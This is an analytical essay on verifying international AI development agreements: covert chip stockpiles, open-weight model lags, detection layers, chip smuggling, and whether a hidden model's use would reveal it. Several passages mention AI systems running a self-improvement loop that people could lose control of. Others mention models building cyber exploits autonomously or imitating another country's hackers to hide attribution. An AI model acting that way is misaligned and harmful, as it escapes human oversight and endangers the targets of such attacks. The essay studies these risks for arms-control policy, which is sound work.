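- With chips that can do the work of *X* researchers, it can do the work of at most *L* + *X*, however capable the AI is.

The exponent reflects an estimate of how poorly one research task substitutes for another. The table applies the model to a hidden project with 100 human researchers. Each entry is the number of researchers whose work the project could do.

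| Share of tasks the AI can do | Chips worth 900 researchers | Chips worth 1,800 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 420 | 470 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 1,840 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 1,900 |

When the AI can do half the tasks, doubling the number of chips adds little to output, and a better AI model adds far more. When it can do 90 percent, doubling the chips nearly doubles output, and a better model adds nothing unless it also uses chips more efficiently. The calculation leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, which would make a small hidden stock more of a handicap. It also leaves out the difficulty of coordinating so many AI researchers, which would reduce the benefit of a large stock.

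A hidden training run could give its owner a qualitative lead at first, but the race could become quantitative once a rival caught up. A rival with a comparable model and ten times the chips would have roughly ten times the research workforce. But if the rival's model could do only half the tasks, most of those extra chips would be wasted until the model improved.

Software could make up for a shortage of chips if its efficiency kept improving fast enough. In simulations that allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, *Efficiency vs Capability* found that AI progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips in 49 percent of cases. The rate of efficiency progress contributed more to the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. That rate is closely related to the one that determines how quickly a compute threshold goes out of date, so better measurements would help with both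 problems.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject counting altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that the same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". This is a good objection to a treaty banning particular uses. It is less persuasive against counting chips, because Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny advanced chips to China, which also requires knowing where the chips go. Their examples of smuggling and access through foreign cloud services do show that such tracking is currently leaky.

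A limit on each state's total stock of chips would become outdated more slowly than a limit on single training runs. It would restrict training, inference and the number of copies together, and a state could not evade it by splitting a run or by moving compute from training to inference. Each chip would still do more every year as software improved. By Huntington's reasoning, the limit would also push the competition towards better algorithms, which inspectors cannot count. A state that found a better algorithm could gain an advantage without exceeding its quota, and keep it until its rival found or copied the algorithm.

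## Would the spread of AI capabilities wipe out a secret lead?

A state that secretly found a better way to build AI would keep its advantage only until its rivals found or copied the method. AI companies tend to match each other's models within months, whereas armies and industries take years to make good use of a new technology. If a hidden project followed the same pattern, the cheating state would lose its lead before gaining much from it. This is the strongest argument for holding AI agreements to the same verification standard as nuclear arms control.

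### How far behind are the followers?

The easiest followers to measure are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each model's lag from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a composite index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagships came out two to six months behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives similar figures, with an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI found that a four-month lag was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

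The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* cautioned that this finding did not predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that two closed models had made in April.

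One of those two was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyber exploits on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, was also strong at building exploits. So even a deliberate attempt to restrict a capability kept it from the public for only a few months.

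These lags probably understate how far behind the followers are. Developers can train their models towards well-known tests, and *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Release dates also don't count the time a finished model spends inside its company. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Followers also delay their releases, but if their delays are shorter, their real lag is longer than the published one.

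An average lag is also a poor guide to breakthroughs, which are the main worry with a secret project. Cloutier and colleagues find that the gap opens each time a leading company introduces a new kind of model, then closes as others work out how to build one. Open models took about 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which many experts regard as the first reliable model for long, multi-step tasks. The shorter second lag supports the case for tolerance, but a trend based on so few breakthroughs could easily fail at the next one.

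### How followers catch up

The Chinese companies have done this with far less computing power. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute can stay close to them.

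Epoch AI thinks the leaders are more likely to out-invent the followers, because testing ideas takes compute and the richest companies can hire the best people. A follower could still have better ideas, though. A shortage of chips pushes researchers to economise, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has produced several influential methods.

Copying a capability is easier than inventing it. Ideas spread through published papers, gossip and researchers who change jobs, and engineers can often reconstruct a method from what its inventor lets slip. Knowing that something is possible also helps. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies built their own within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

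A follower can also learn from a rival's model by distillation. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this reduces the compute needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, though probably less than tenfold. Distillation takes little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But the follower must have access to the rival's model, which a company can deny by keeping its best model to itself.

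American agencies and companies tightened their defences against distillation in autumn 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro still narrowed the gap. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, considers this a direct counterexample to the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation. The evidence is weaker than 佘 suggests, because Moonshot might have collected its data earlier or slipped past the new defences. Still, the episode suggests that blocking one channel is not enough to stop a capable follower.

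Finally, better chips and training methods keep reducing the cost of existing AI capabilities. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

All this shows that a developer with few chips can follow closely, but it is much weaker evidence that such a developer could lead. Copying and distillation bring a follower up to the frontier, but only its own inventions can take it further. A covert project that hoped to pull ahead would have to rely on invention, where small developers have the least advantage.

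### From a better model to national power

Even a state that pulled ahead would have to put its model to use. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is likely to be slow. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to adopt them and spreading them through the economy as separate stages, each with its own speed limits. Organisations must test a system, retrain staff and rearrange their work before they benefit much. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its transformative effects to take decades.

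The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies similar reasoning to great powers in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Britain led in steam power but lost its economic lead to the United States and Germany, and the United States later outpaced Japan in computing because it spread the technology more widely through its economy. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding told Wang (2025) that the countries that came out ahead were not necessarily those that monopolised the most advanced technology. If Ding is right, having a better model for a few months would matter much less than having many ordinary engineers who can put a good-enough one to work. A country that cheated would be at a particular disadvantage, because it can't spread a secret model through thousands of firms.

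Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a military innovation spreads slowly if it is expensive or requires deep organisational change, and that its inventor may not be the one to master it. Britain, for example, pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies learned to fight with carriers in large groups. In a 2018 essay, Horowitz called AI an enabling technology, more like the combustion engine than a weapon. He expected it to spread quickly among militaries if it came from commercial research, and more slowly if its uses were purely military. A secret state project would be closer to the second case, so the inventor could keep its lead for longer.

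The rapid progress of 2026 has not changed these views much. Ding told UBS that year that the United States was well placed to lead an "AI diffusion marathon" and that China trailed in cloud computing and the digitisation of business records. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still defends the "normal technology" framework, but says it holds unless there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change would limit the speed of AI's effects more than technical progress would. They take self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In the first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents.

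That condition matters here because the case for strict verification depends on a software feedback loop, which is one of the few things Narayanan agrees could break the historical pattern. Narayanan thinks automating individual tasks is unlikely to cause such a break, because people will still have to do the work that is hard to specify. But if AI could run the whole process of improving itself, Narayanan thinks people could lose control of it. Narayanan would rather regulate that closed loop than set compute thresholds.

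AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* counters that the pace will be set not by the average user but by the most aggressive adopters, above all AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research almost at once, because it has the skills and faces few rules.

Cyberattacks are another exception. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, writing that an attacker can do harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. Epoch AI showed how quickly this can happen. Its researchers had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox versions for about $1,000 each.

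Slow adoption therefore makes it doubtful that a hidden training run would soon give a state a dominant economy or a transformed army. But it would do little to stop the state from using the resulting model to speed up AI research or break into its rival's networks, since a small, skilled group could do either.

### How much capability is three months?

A lag of a few months sounds short, but its importance depends on how fast the frontier is moving. METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so a lag of *m* months separates two models by a factor of 2<sup>*m*/3.6</sup>:

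| Follower's lag | Leader's time horizon compared with the follower's | Follower's horizon if the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 15 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 8.5 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.7 hours |

A three-month lead gives the leader a better version of what the follower has. If the lead is twelve months, the leader's model can manage projects that take several days, while the follower's still has trouble with tasks that take an afternoon.

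A modest difference can still matter when a task has to be completed in full. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. If METR's horizons carried over to hacking, which nobody has established, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete an attack of that length more than half the time, and one with a 15-hour horizon less than half the time. But the weaker model could sometimes succeed if its owner tried several times, so the stronger model's owner would not have a monopoly even on attacks like this.

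A lag can also shrink in months while the difference in ability grows. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, an eight-month lag before the change means a 2.2-fold difference in ability, while a five-month lag after it means a 2.6-fold difference. The narrower cyber gap that AISI measured in 2026 therefore does not prove that open models have come closer to the frontier in ability.

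### What an agreement does to the lag

All these lags come from open competition, in which followers advance as fast as they can and leaders sell most of what they build. The gaps between the top companies are often even smaller. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But we can infer almost nothing from such gaps about how far ahead a cheat would be of a rival that is keeping its promise to slow down.

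The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes backward-looking gaps from forward-looking ones. Raschka's 93 days is a backward-looking gap, which measures how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. A state worried about cheating needs the forward-looking gap, which measures how long it will take to reach what the cheater has now. The two gaps are equal only if the follower keeps up the pace the leader set. A follower that has stopped because of an agreement will not catch up until it discovers the violation or the agreement ends.

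Secrecy would also block most of the ways rivals could copy a project's work. A covert project publishes no papers, sells no access to its model and tries to keep its researchers from leaving. Its rivals don't even learn that its breakthrough is possible, while its own researchers can still read whatever honest researchers publish. A spy who stole the model's weights could wipe out the lead immediately, but an honest state with a spy in that position would already have detected the violation.

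The cheat's main handicap is having fewer chips. The table compares a hypothetical hidden project, with enough chips to advance at 30 percent of the frontier's current pace, with an honest rival after one year. It assumes that the two start level and work independently.

| Honest rival's pace | Hidden project's pace | Hidden project after a year | Difference in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 8.4 months behind | Rival's is 5 times as long |
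| 50% | 30% | 2.4 months behind | Rival's is 1.6 times as long |
| 0% | 30% | 3.6 months ahead | Project's is twice as long |
| 0% | 90% | 10.8 months ahead | Project's is 8 times as long |

The first row resembles Daley's proposal, which allows declared runs of any size. The hidden project could borrow ideas from its own country's declared work, so it would not fall as far behind as that row shows, but it would need an unusual discovery to get ahead. The third row represents a complete halt to frontier development. In the last row, the hidden project works three times as fast because of its own AI.

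A secret lead could last for months after its discovery. Suppose inspectors find the project in the third row after a year, and the honest state needs three months to restart its own programme. When it restarts, the cheat is 4.5 months ahead. If the honest state then advances at full pace and the cheat stays at 30 percent of that pace, the honest state catches up after about six and a half more months, more than nine months after the discovery. If the cheat also returns to full pace, the honest state cannot catch up by training alone. It would need more chips, better ideas or a chance to copy the cheat's work, and copying would become easier only if the cheat started selling its model or publishing its methods.

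Short lags are a much better argument for tolerance in an agreement to declare training runs than in an agreement to stop them, because a halt removes the competition that made the lags short. Keeping its staff and chips ready for a quick restart would help the honest state, but it might also make its rival nervous.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw a different conclusion from short lags. They expect any attempt to keep AI capabilities from spreading to erode constantly, because adversaries can match the frontier within months. They would rather invest in making society resilient. This is a reason to avoid some agreements, but not a reason to verify them more leniently. The objection is weaker for a deal between the United States and China, which together have received about four-fifths of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022. If the two froze the frontier, other countries could still catch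 up, but they would have much less compute to move past it.

### Do short leads leave anything lasting behind?

The lags show how long a lead in models lasts, but a state could use a short lead to gain something that outlives it. Anthropic's business offers one test of this. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that the company has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it released its coding tool, Claude Code, to the public in May 2025. Open models kept catching up, and by August 2026 Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the team's own set of benchmarks. The team still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because of the products Anthropic had built around it. But Anthropic kept releasing better models, so its revenue did not come from one brief lead. The comparison is also limited because a coerced state, unlike a customer, cannot leave.

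The restricted release of Mythos Preview is closer to the military question. Defenders with access used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A state that had such a model to itself might have kept those flaws secret and used them for spying or sabotage. Researchers could test whether this advantage would survive the arrival of similar models elsewhere by giving a later open-weight model the unpatched versions of that software and counting how many of the same flaws it finds. If it finds most of them, a rival that catches up can soon fix the flaws, but if it finds few, even a five-month lead could leave an attacker with flaws to exploit for years.

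Governments could also test new models against older ones. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so tests on them show what a model can attack but not whether an older model could stop it. It would be more useful to have the newest model attack a network that defenders had protected with a model three, six or twelve months older. If the attacks kept succeeding when the defenders' model was only three months older, the short lags in the published figures would not be very reassuring.

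If the leaders' own AI were speeding up their research faster than ideas could spread, the best evidence would be followers falling further behind in ability despite steady access to chips and published research. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag recently rose from about three months to four, but that change is too small to mean much. Governments would also need regular figures on unreleased models.

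The slower, economic route to power is easier to monitor. Ding suggests tracking which industries hire people with AI skills and how many tokens different sectors use, and would ignore surveys in which 90 percent of firms say they are "using AI". If output rose quickly in the industries that used the most AI, and more slowly in similar industries using older models, a few months' lead would be worth more than Ding's historical evidence suggests.

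## How large a secret AI project could go unnoticed, and how far would it get?

A hidden project's capabilities depend above all on how many chips it has that the other party does not know about. Researchers usually count these in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Estimates of how many a state could hide range from about ten thousand to a few million. A project at the low end would need most of a year to train a model like many of today's best, while one at the high end would need about a day.

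### What makes a large project visible

Advanced AI chips come from a narrow supply chain. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few plants could count new chips as they left the factory and track them to data centers. Chips that already exist when an agreement begins would be harder to track because inspectors would first have to find them.

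Power and cooling make the largest sites conspicuous. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automated classifier recognised every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than the classifier, so 10 megawatts is not a firm lower limit for detection.

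Nobody had tried to hide those sites. Against a state that did try, Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be hard to conceal. They also use ownership records to set a rough ceiling. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Investigators could probably trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. However, knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centers, compiled from public sources, covers only 15 percent of the chips.

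### Six layers of detection

Any one of these signs can fail, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification.

| Layer | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip does | Existing chips may be insecure, and states may distrust the supplier |
| Network taps | Compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
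| Sensors in data centers | Check whether the declared work accounts for the power used | Analysts need computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage and protect staff who report violations | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Bring out inconsistencies between staff | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence through agents, intercepts and hacking | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

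If each of the six layers independently has a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, all six will miss it about 1.6 percent of the time, and the last three alone will miss it 12.5 percent of the time. The second figure is more relevant to an agreement signed soon, because the last three layers need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to evade the first three until engineers have made substantial progress on them.

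The layers that rely on people should work better against larger projects. If each employee had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project of 100 people would have a 37 percent chance of staying secret that year, and a project of 500 would have less than a 1 percent chance. But people in a police state do not decide independently. The Soviet biological weapons programme had 65,000 staff and still kept its scale secret for well over a decade.

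A device attached to a chip can only report on that chip, so the first three layers do little by themselves to find chips that are missing from the records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI study, therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centers. Scher and Thiergart think such a search might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but that a state could hide smaller sites and pool their computing power. Inspectors could start counting chips by hand as soon as governments let them in, but chips that securely report their own location are at least two years away.

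Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make cheating far harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take more than 100 times as long. This aim is very demanding. An H100 delivers about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second in training, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. At that rate, 29,000 chips can complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. To stretch the run to 10,000 days, or 27 years, an agreement would have to limit the cheat to 290 chips, too few for any satellite to find. For a run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations, the limit would be 29,000 hidden chips. Scher and Thiergart add that less effective measures would still be useful, especially in combination.

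### How many chips could a state hide?

The most detailed estimate comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence and to delay its development until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this deal, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict it. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, argued in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that verification is feasible because about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that states could declare. He also argued that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

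The authors estimate with 80 percent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. They assume that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, and that both China's diversion and US enforcement are competent. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is reportedly 1.5 million before accounting for detection. One author says that the branch of the scenario with a covert project assumes about 500,000, or 0.25 percent of the world total.

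In *Plan A*, a post on what the scenario left unfinished, Larsen (2026) says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The estimate also depends on what counts as evidence, because a diversion that left no unambiguous proof might still arouse strong suspicion, and governments often have to act on suspicion. However, even a perfect inventory of the large data centers would leave the remaining 1 percent of compute unchecked. In 2029, that would be two million H100-equivalents, four times as many as the covert project has.

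*AI 2040* considers a covert Chinese project, but the United States could hide the same number of chips more easily. If America still had about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2029 and China about 10 percent, 500,000 H100-equivalents would be 2.5 percent of China's stock but 0.35 percent of America's. To be equally sure that no project of that size was hidden, China would have to account for American chips about seven times as precisely as the United States accounted for Chinese ones.

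### How long would a hidden training run take?

The table shows how long hidden stocks of chips of different sizes would take to complete a single run, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 10<sup>28</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |
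| 100,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 500,000 | 6 days | 58 days | 19 months |
| 2.8 million | 1 day | 10 days | 3.4 months |

Some of the best current models took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than this, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that many took far less. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replied to that post that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Nesov guesses 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for Claude Fable 5.0 and about 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> for a larger model that Anthropic has delayed until January 2027. A project with 500,000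 H100-equivalents could complete the smaller run in 17 days and the larger in 87.

These times cover only the final run. Researchers also need chips for experiments and failed attempts, and to run the finished model. If the final run used a tenth of the project's total computing, a 500,000-chip project to build a model of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would last 19 months. If monitors had an independent 10 percent chance of detecting the project each month, they would catch it about 18 percent of the time during the 58-day final run, but 86 percent of the time over the full 19 months.

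### Where does a compute threshold have to sit?

Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals to ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The covert project in *AI 2040* could reach the lowest limit in about 80 minutes and the highest in 58 days. Lowering the limit would restrict what states may do with the chips they declare, but it would not slow a hidden project, which is already breaking the rules and is limited by the number of chips it has.

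The parties therefore have to ask how large a run is dangerous and how many chips could complete it before anyone noticed. The next table gives the largest hidden stock of chips that would still take at least a year to complete the run.

| Smallest dangerous run | Largest tolerable hidden stock | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>28</sup> operations | 790,000 | 0.4% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> operations | 79,000 | 0.04% |
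| 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 7,900 | 0.004% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 790 | 0.0004% |

If danger begins at 10<sup>28</sup> operations, counting chips to within a quarter of a percent gives the other party more than a year. This tolerance is similar to those in nuclear arms control. If danger begins at 10<sup>26</sup>, the parties have to find chip stocks slightly smaller than satellites can reliably spot even when nobody is hiding them. The danger threshold also falls as training methods improve, so an agreement that started in the first row of the table would move to lower rows over time.

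Leading companies have begun to discuss limits based on measures other than compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), gives the company's own figures and discusses the drawbacks of such a limit. Loss measures what a model has learned more directly than compute does. But nobody can measure the loss of a model they don't know exists, so an agreement based on loss would still have to account for chips.

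### What chip smuggling reveals

Governments are nowhere near this accuracy today. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that chips smuggled into China or located abroad and used remotely probably make up almost half of the country's AI computing power.

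Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Fifty thousand chips are about 0.25 percent of the 20.2 million in the world, the same share that the covert project has in *AI 2040*. If all 50,000 were H100s, they could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 58 days.

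Grunewald also cites a report, based on two people's accounts, that about 240,000 banned chips were shipped into China. That would be 1.2 percent of the world's chips, near the top of the range in *AI 2040*. It is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases.

Documents confirm far fewer smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. It also identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million, which would be roughly 400 chips at the average price Megaspeed paid. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. Trade data that Stewart (2026) describes in Epoch AI's newsletter suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, or roughly 90,000 chips at the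 same price. Estimates range from a few hundred chips to a few hundred thousand, which is a sign that the chips are poorly tracked.

Still, export controls are an imperfect guide to how well an inspected agreement would work. China never agreed to them, so it doesn't have to declare the chips or let anyone count them. Some of the access was also legal, because Chinese companies may generally rent chips in Southeast Asia as long as neither the owner nor its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China. An agreement that counted chips wherever they were would cover these too. The US government also hasn't enforced the rules as strictly as it could. FDD (2026), an American think tank, criticised official guidance for letting firms keep using chips they had bought without a licence and for not requiring chip makers to check where their orders ended up.

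Basic checks might have caught some of the diversions. A little-known firm in Bangkok reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, so an inspector would have had good reason to ask where the servers were.

In other ways, an agreement would be harder to police. Most known smuggling cases involve companies looking for profit, while a state that cheated would have its own intelligence services and could pressure witnesses. It would also control its domestic chip factories, which export controls on American chips do not cover. Chips already smuggled would be missing from the sales records that inspectors used to check the first declarations. The smuggling evidence is therefore most worrying for the start of an agreement. Once inspectors are watching the factories,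 a cheating state would find it much harder to add to its hidden stock.

### How far would the project get?

In *AI 2040*, about half of the world's computing power goes to AI research and development. The open projects therefore have about 100 million H100-equivalents for research, 200 times as many as the covert one. One reader took the scenario to imply that the covert project would need until about 2044 to build superintelligence, which an open race would have produced around 2031. The reader asked how a year or so of work could take more than a decade. An author replied that progress depends heavily on compute and the covert project has very little of it.

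How far a secret project would get depends on how quickly extra research effort runs into diminishing returns. In the standard model of research, progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power *λ*. If effort is proportional to chips, a project with one two-hundredth of the open projects' chips progresses at 1/200<sup>*λ*</sup> of their pace. It would need about 14 years to match one year of their progress if *λ* is 0.5, but less than four years if *λ* is 0.25. The second case is close to the 30 percent pace assumed earlier, at which a hidden project pulls ahead of a rival that has stopped completely.

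The covert project would also be large in absolute terms. Even if its model needed 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, 500,000 H100-equivalents could in theory run about 860,000 copies, each writing ten million tokens a day. If the model could do AI research by itself, the project could use those copies to run a software feedback loop. One *AI 2040* author therefore worries much more about covert projects if the deal comes late, when AI has already begun to speed up AI research. The project would then be closer to having models that could do the research by themselves.

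Plan A might also help the covert project by requiring companies to publish their AI research. The project could then use every new training method without having to discover it. Plan A accepts this, but argues that ideas are hard to keep secret anyway, and that open research lets governments see what companies are doing and gives companies less reason to look for breakthroughs they could keep to themselves. Under Plan A, most progress would come from larger training runs, which a covert project could not copy, and regulators would steer researchers towards methods that only work at large scale.

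This defence is weaker if dangerous models need little compute. It was that publishing methods is safe because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN argues that Anthropic's disclosure undermines this, since unmonitored clusters may be large enough already or soon. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If the best new methods make training three times as efficient, as Nesov estimates, a model like Fable 5.0 would still need about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That would take more than nine months on 10,000 hidden chips, or six days on 500,000.

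Davidson objects to making the open projects larger because the extra chips would let everyone race much faster if the agreement collapsed. *AI 2040* proposes that states be able to destroy the data centers built since the deal if that happens. The alternative is to restrict the supply of chips and let research continue, but then the hidden stock would be a larger share of the total. Kokotajlo's team accepts that 100,000 hidden chips, which would give little advantage under Plan A, might give one if the world had dismantled its chip industry.

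If the covert project keeps its 500,000 H100-equivalents while the world's total doubles every year, its share falls from 0.25 percent to 0.03 percent in three years, so a state that fears being overtaken can worry less. Meanwhile, published research makes each hidden chip more productive. If training becomes ten times as efficient each year, then after three years the project can train in 58 days a model that would have taken it almost 160 years at the start. A state that fears losing control of any sufficiently powerful AI, whoever builds it, has more reason to worry each year and would need to find smaller and smaller hidden stocks of chips.

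## If the training went unseen, would the use of the model give it away?

A trained model gives its owner no advantage until somebody runs it. Monitors who miss a hidden training run may still notice the work of turning the model into research, economic, cyber or military advantage. Their chance of noticing depends on what the cheating state wants to do with the model. A state that plans to build thousands of interceptors needs factories, while one that plans to read its rival's messages may need only the chips that trained the model.

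### Which uses leave traces?

A cheat need not go through all the stages below, or take them in this order.

| Stage | What outsiders might notice | How easily a state could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Inference at scale | Power use and heat at the hidden site | Easily, if nobody found the site during training |
| Research | Results ahead of known methods, or scientists who stop publishing | Easily |
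| Cyber operations | Intrusions and unexplained failures | Spying easily, sabotage less so |
| New factories and robots | Construction, power demand, orders for machinery | With difficulty |
| Weapons tests | Missile flights, trials at sea | With difficulty, unless the weapon is software |
| Deployment | New equipment in the field | With difficulty, unless the weapon is software |

Running the model adds few traces, because the cheat can use the same chips in the same building. It does give monitors more time to find the site. If they have an independent 10 percent chance each month, they have a 72 percent chance of finding it during another year of operation. But Daley's proposed agreement covers large training runs and not inference, so the cheat could also copy the finished model onto declared chips and run it in a lawful data center alongside ordinary customers' work.

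Research can be almost as hard to detect. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. If that pace lasted until 2040, the field would make a century of progress in ten years. If a state did this in secret, using sensors it already had, others would have little to photograph.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. A similar silence about AI would be a weaker clue, because the leading companies already keep many of their methods secret.

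Victims of cyber operations often see the effects without knowing who caused them. Iranian engineers reportedly blamed faulty parts for some of the damage done by Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an enrichment plant. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that advanced AI could imitate the coding style and habits of another country's hackers. The victim of an AI-assisted attack might therefore know that something was wrong without suspecting a hidden model.

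Factories are much harder to hide. They need land, power, machinery and workers, and they take months or years to build. American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar years before it was due to operate. A disarming first strike that depended on a thousand new interceptors would probably give similar warning. An attack on command networks would not, nor would a software feedback loop, which could produce several generations of models before the cheat built anything.

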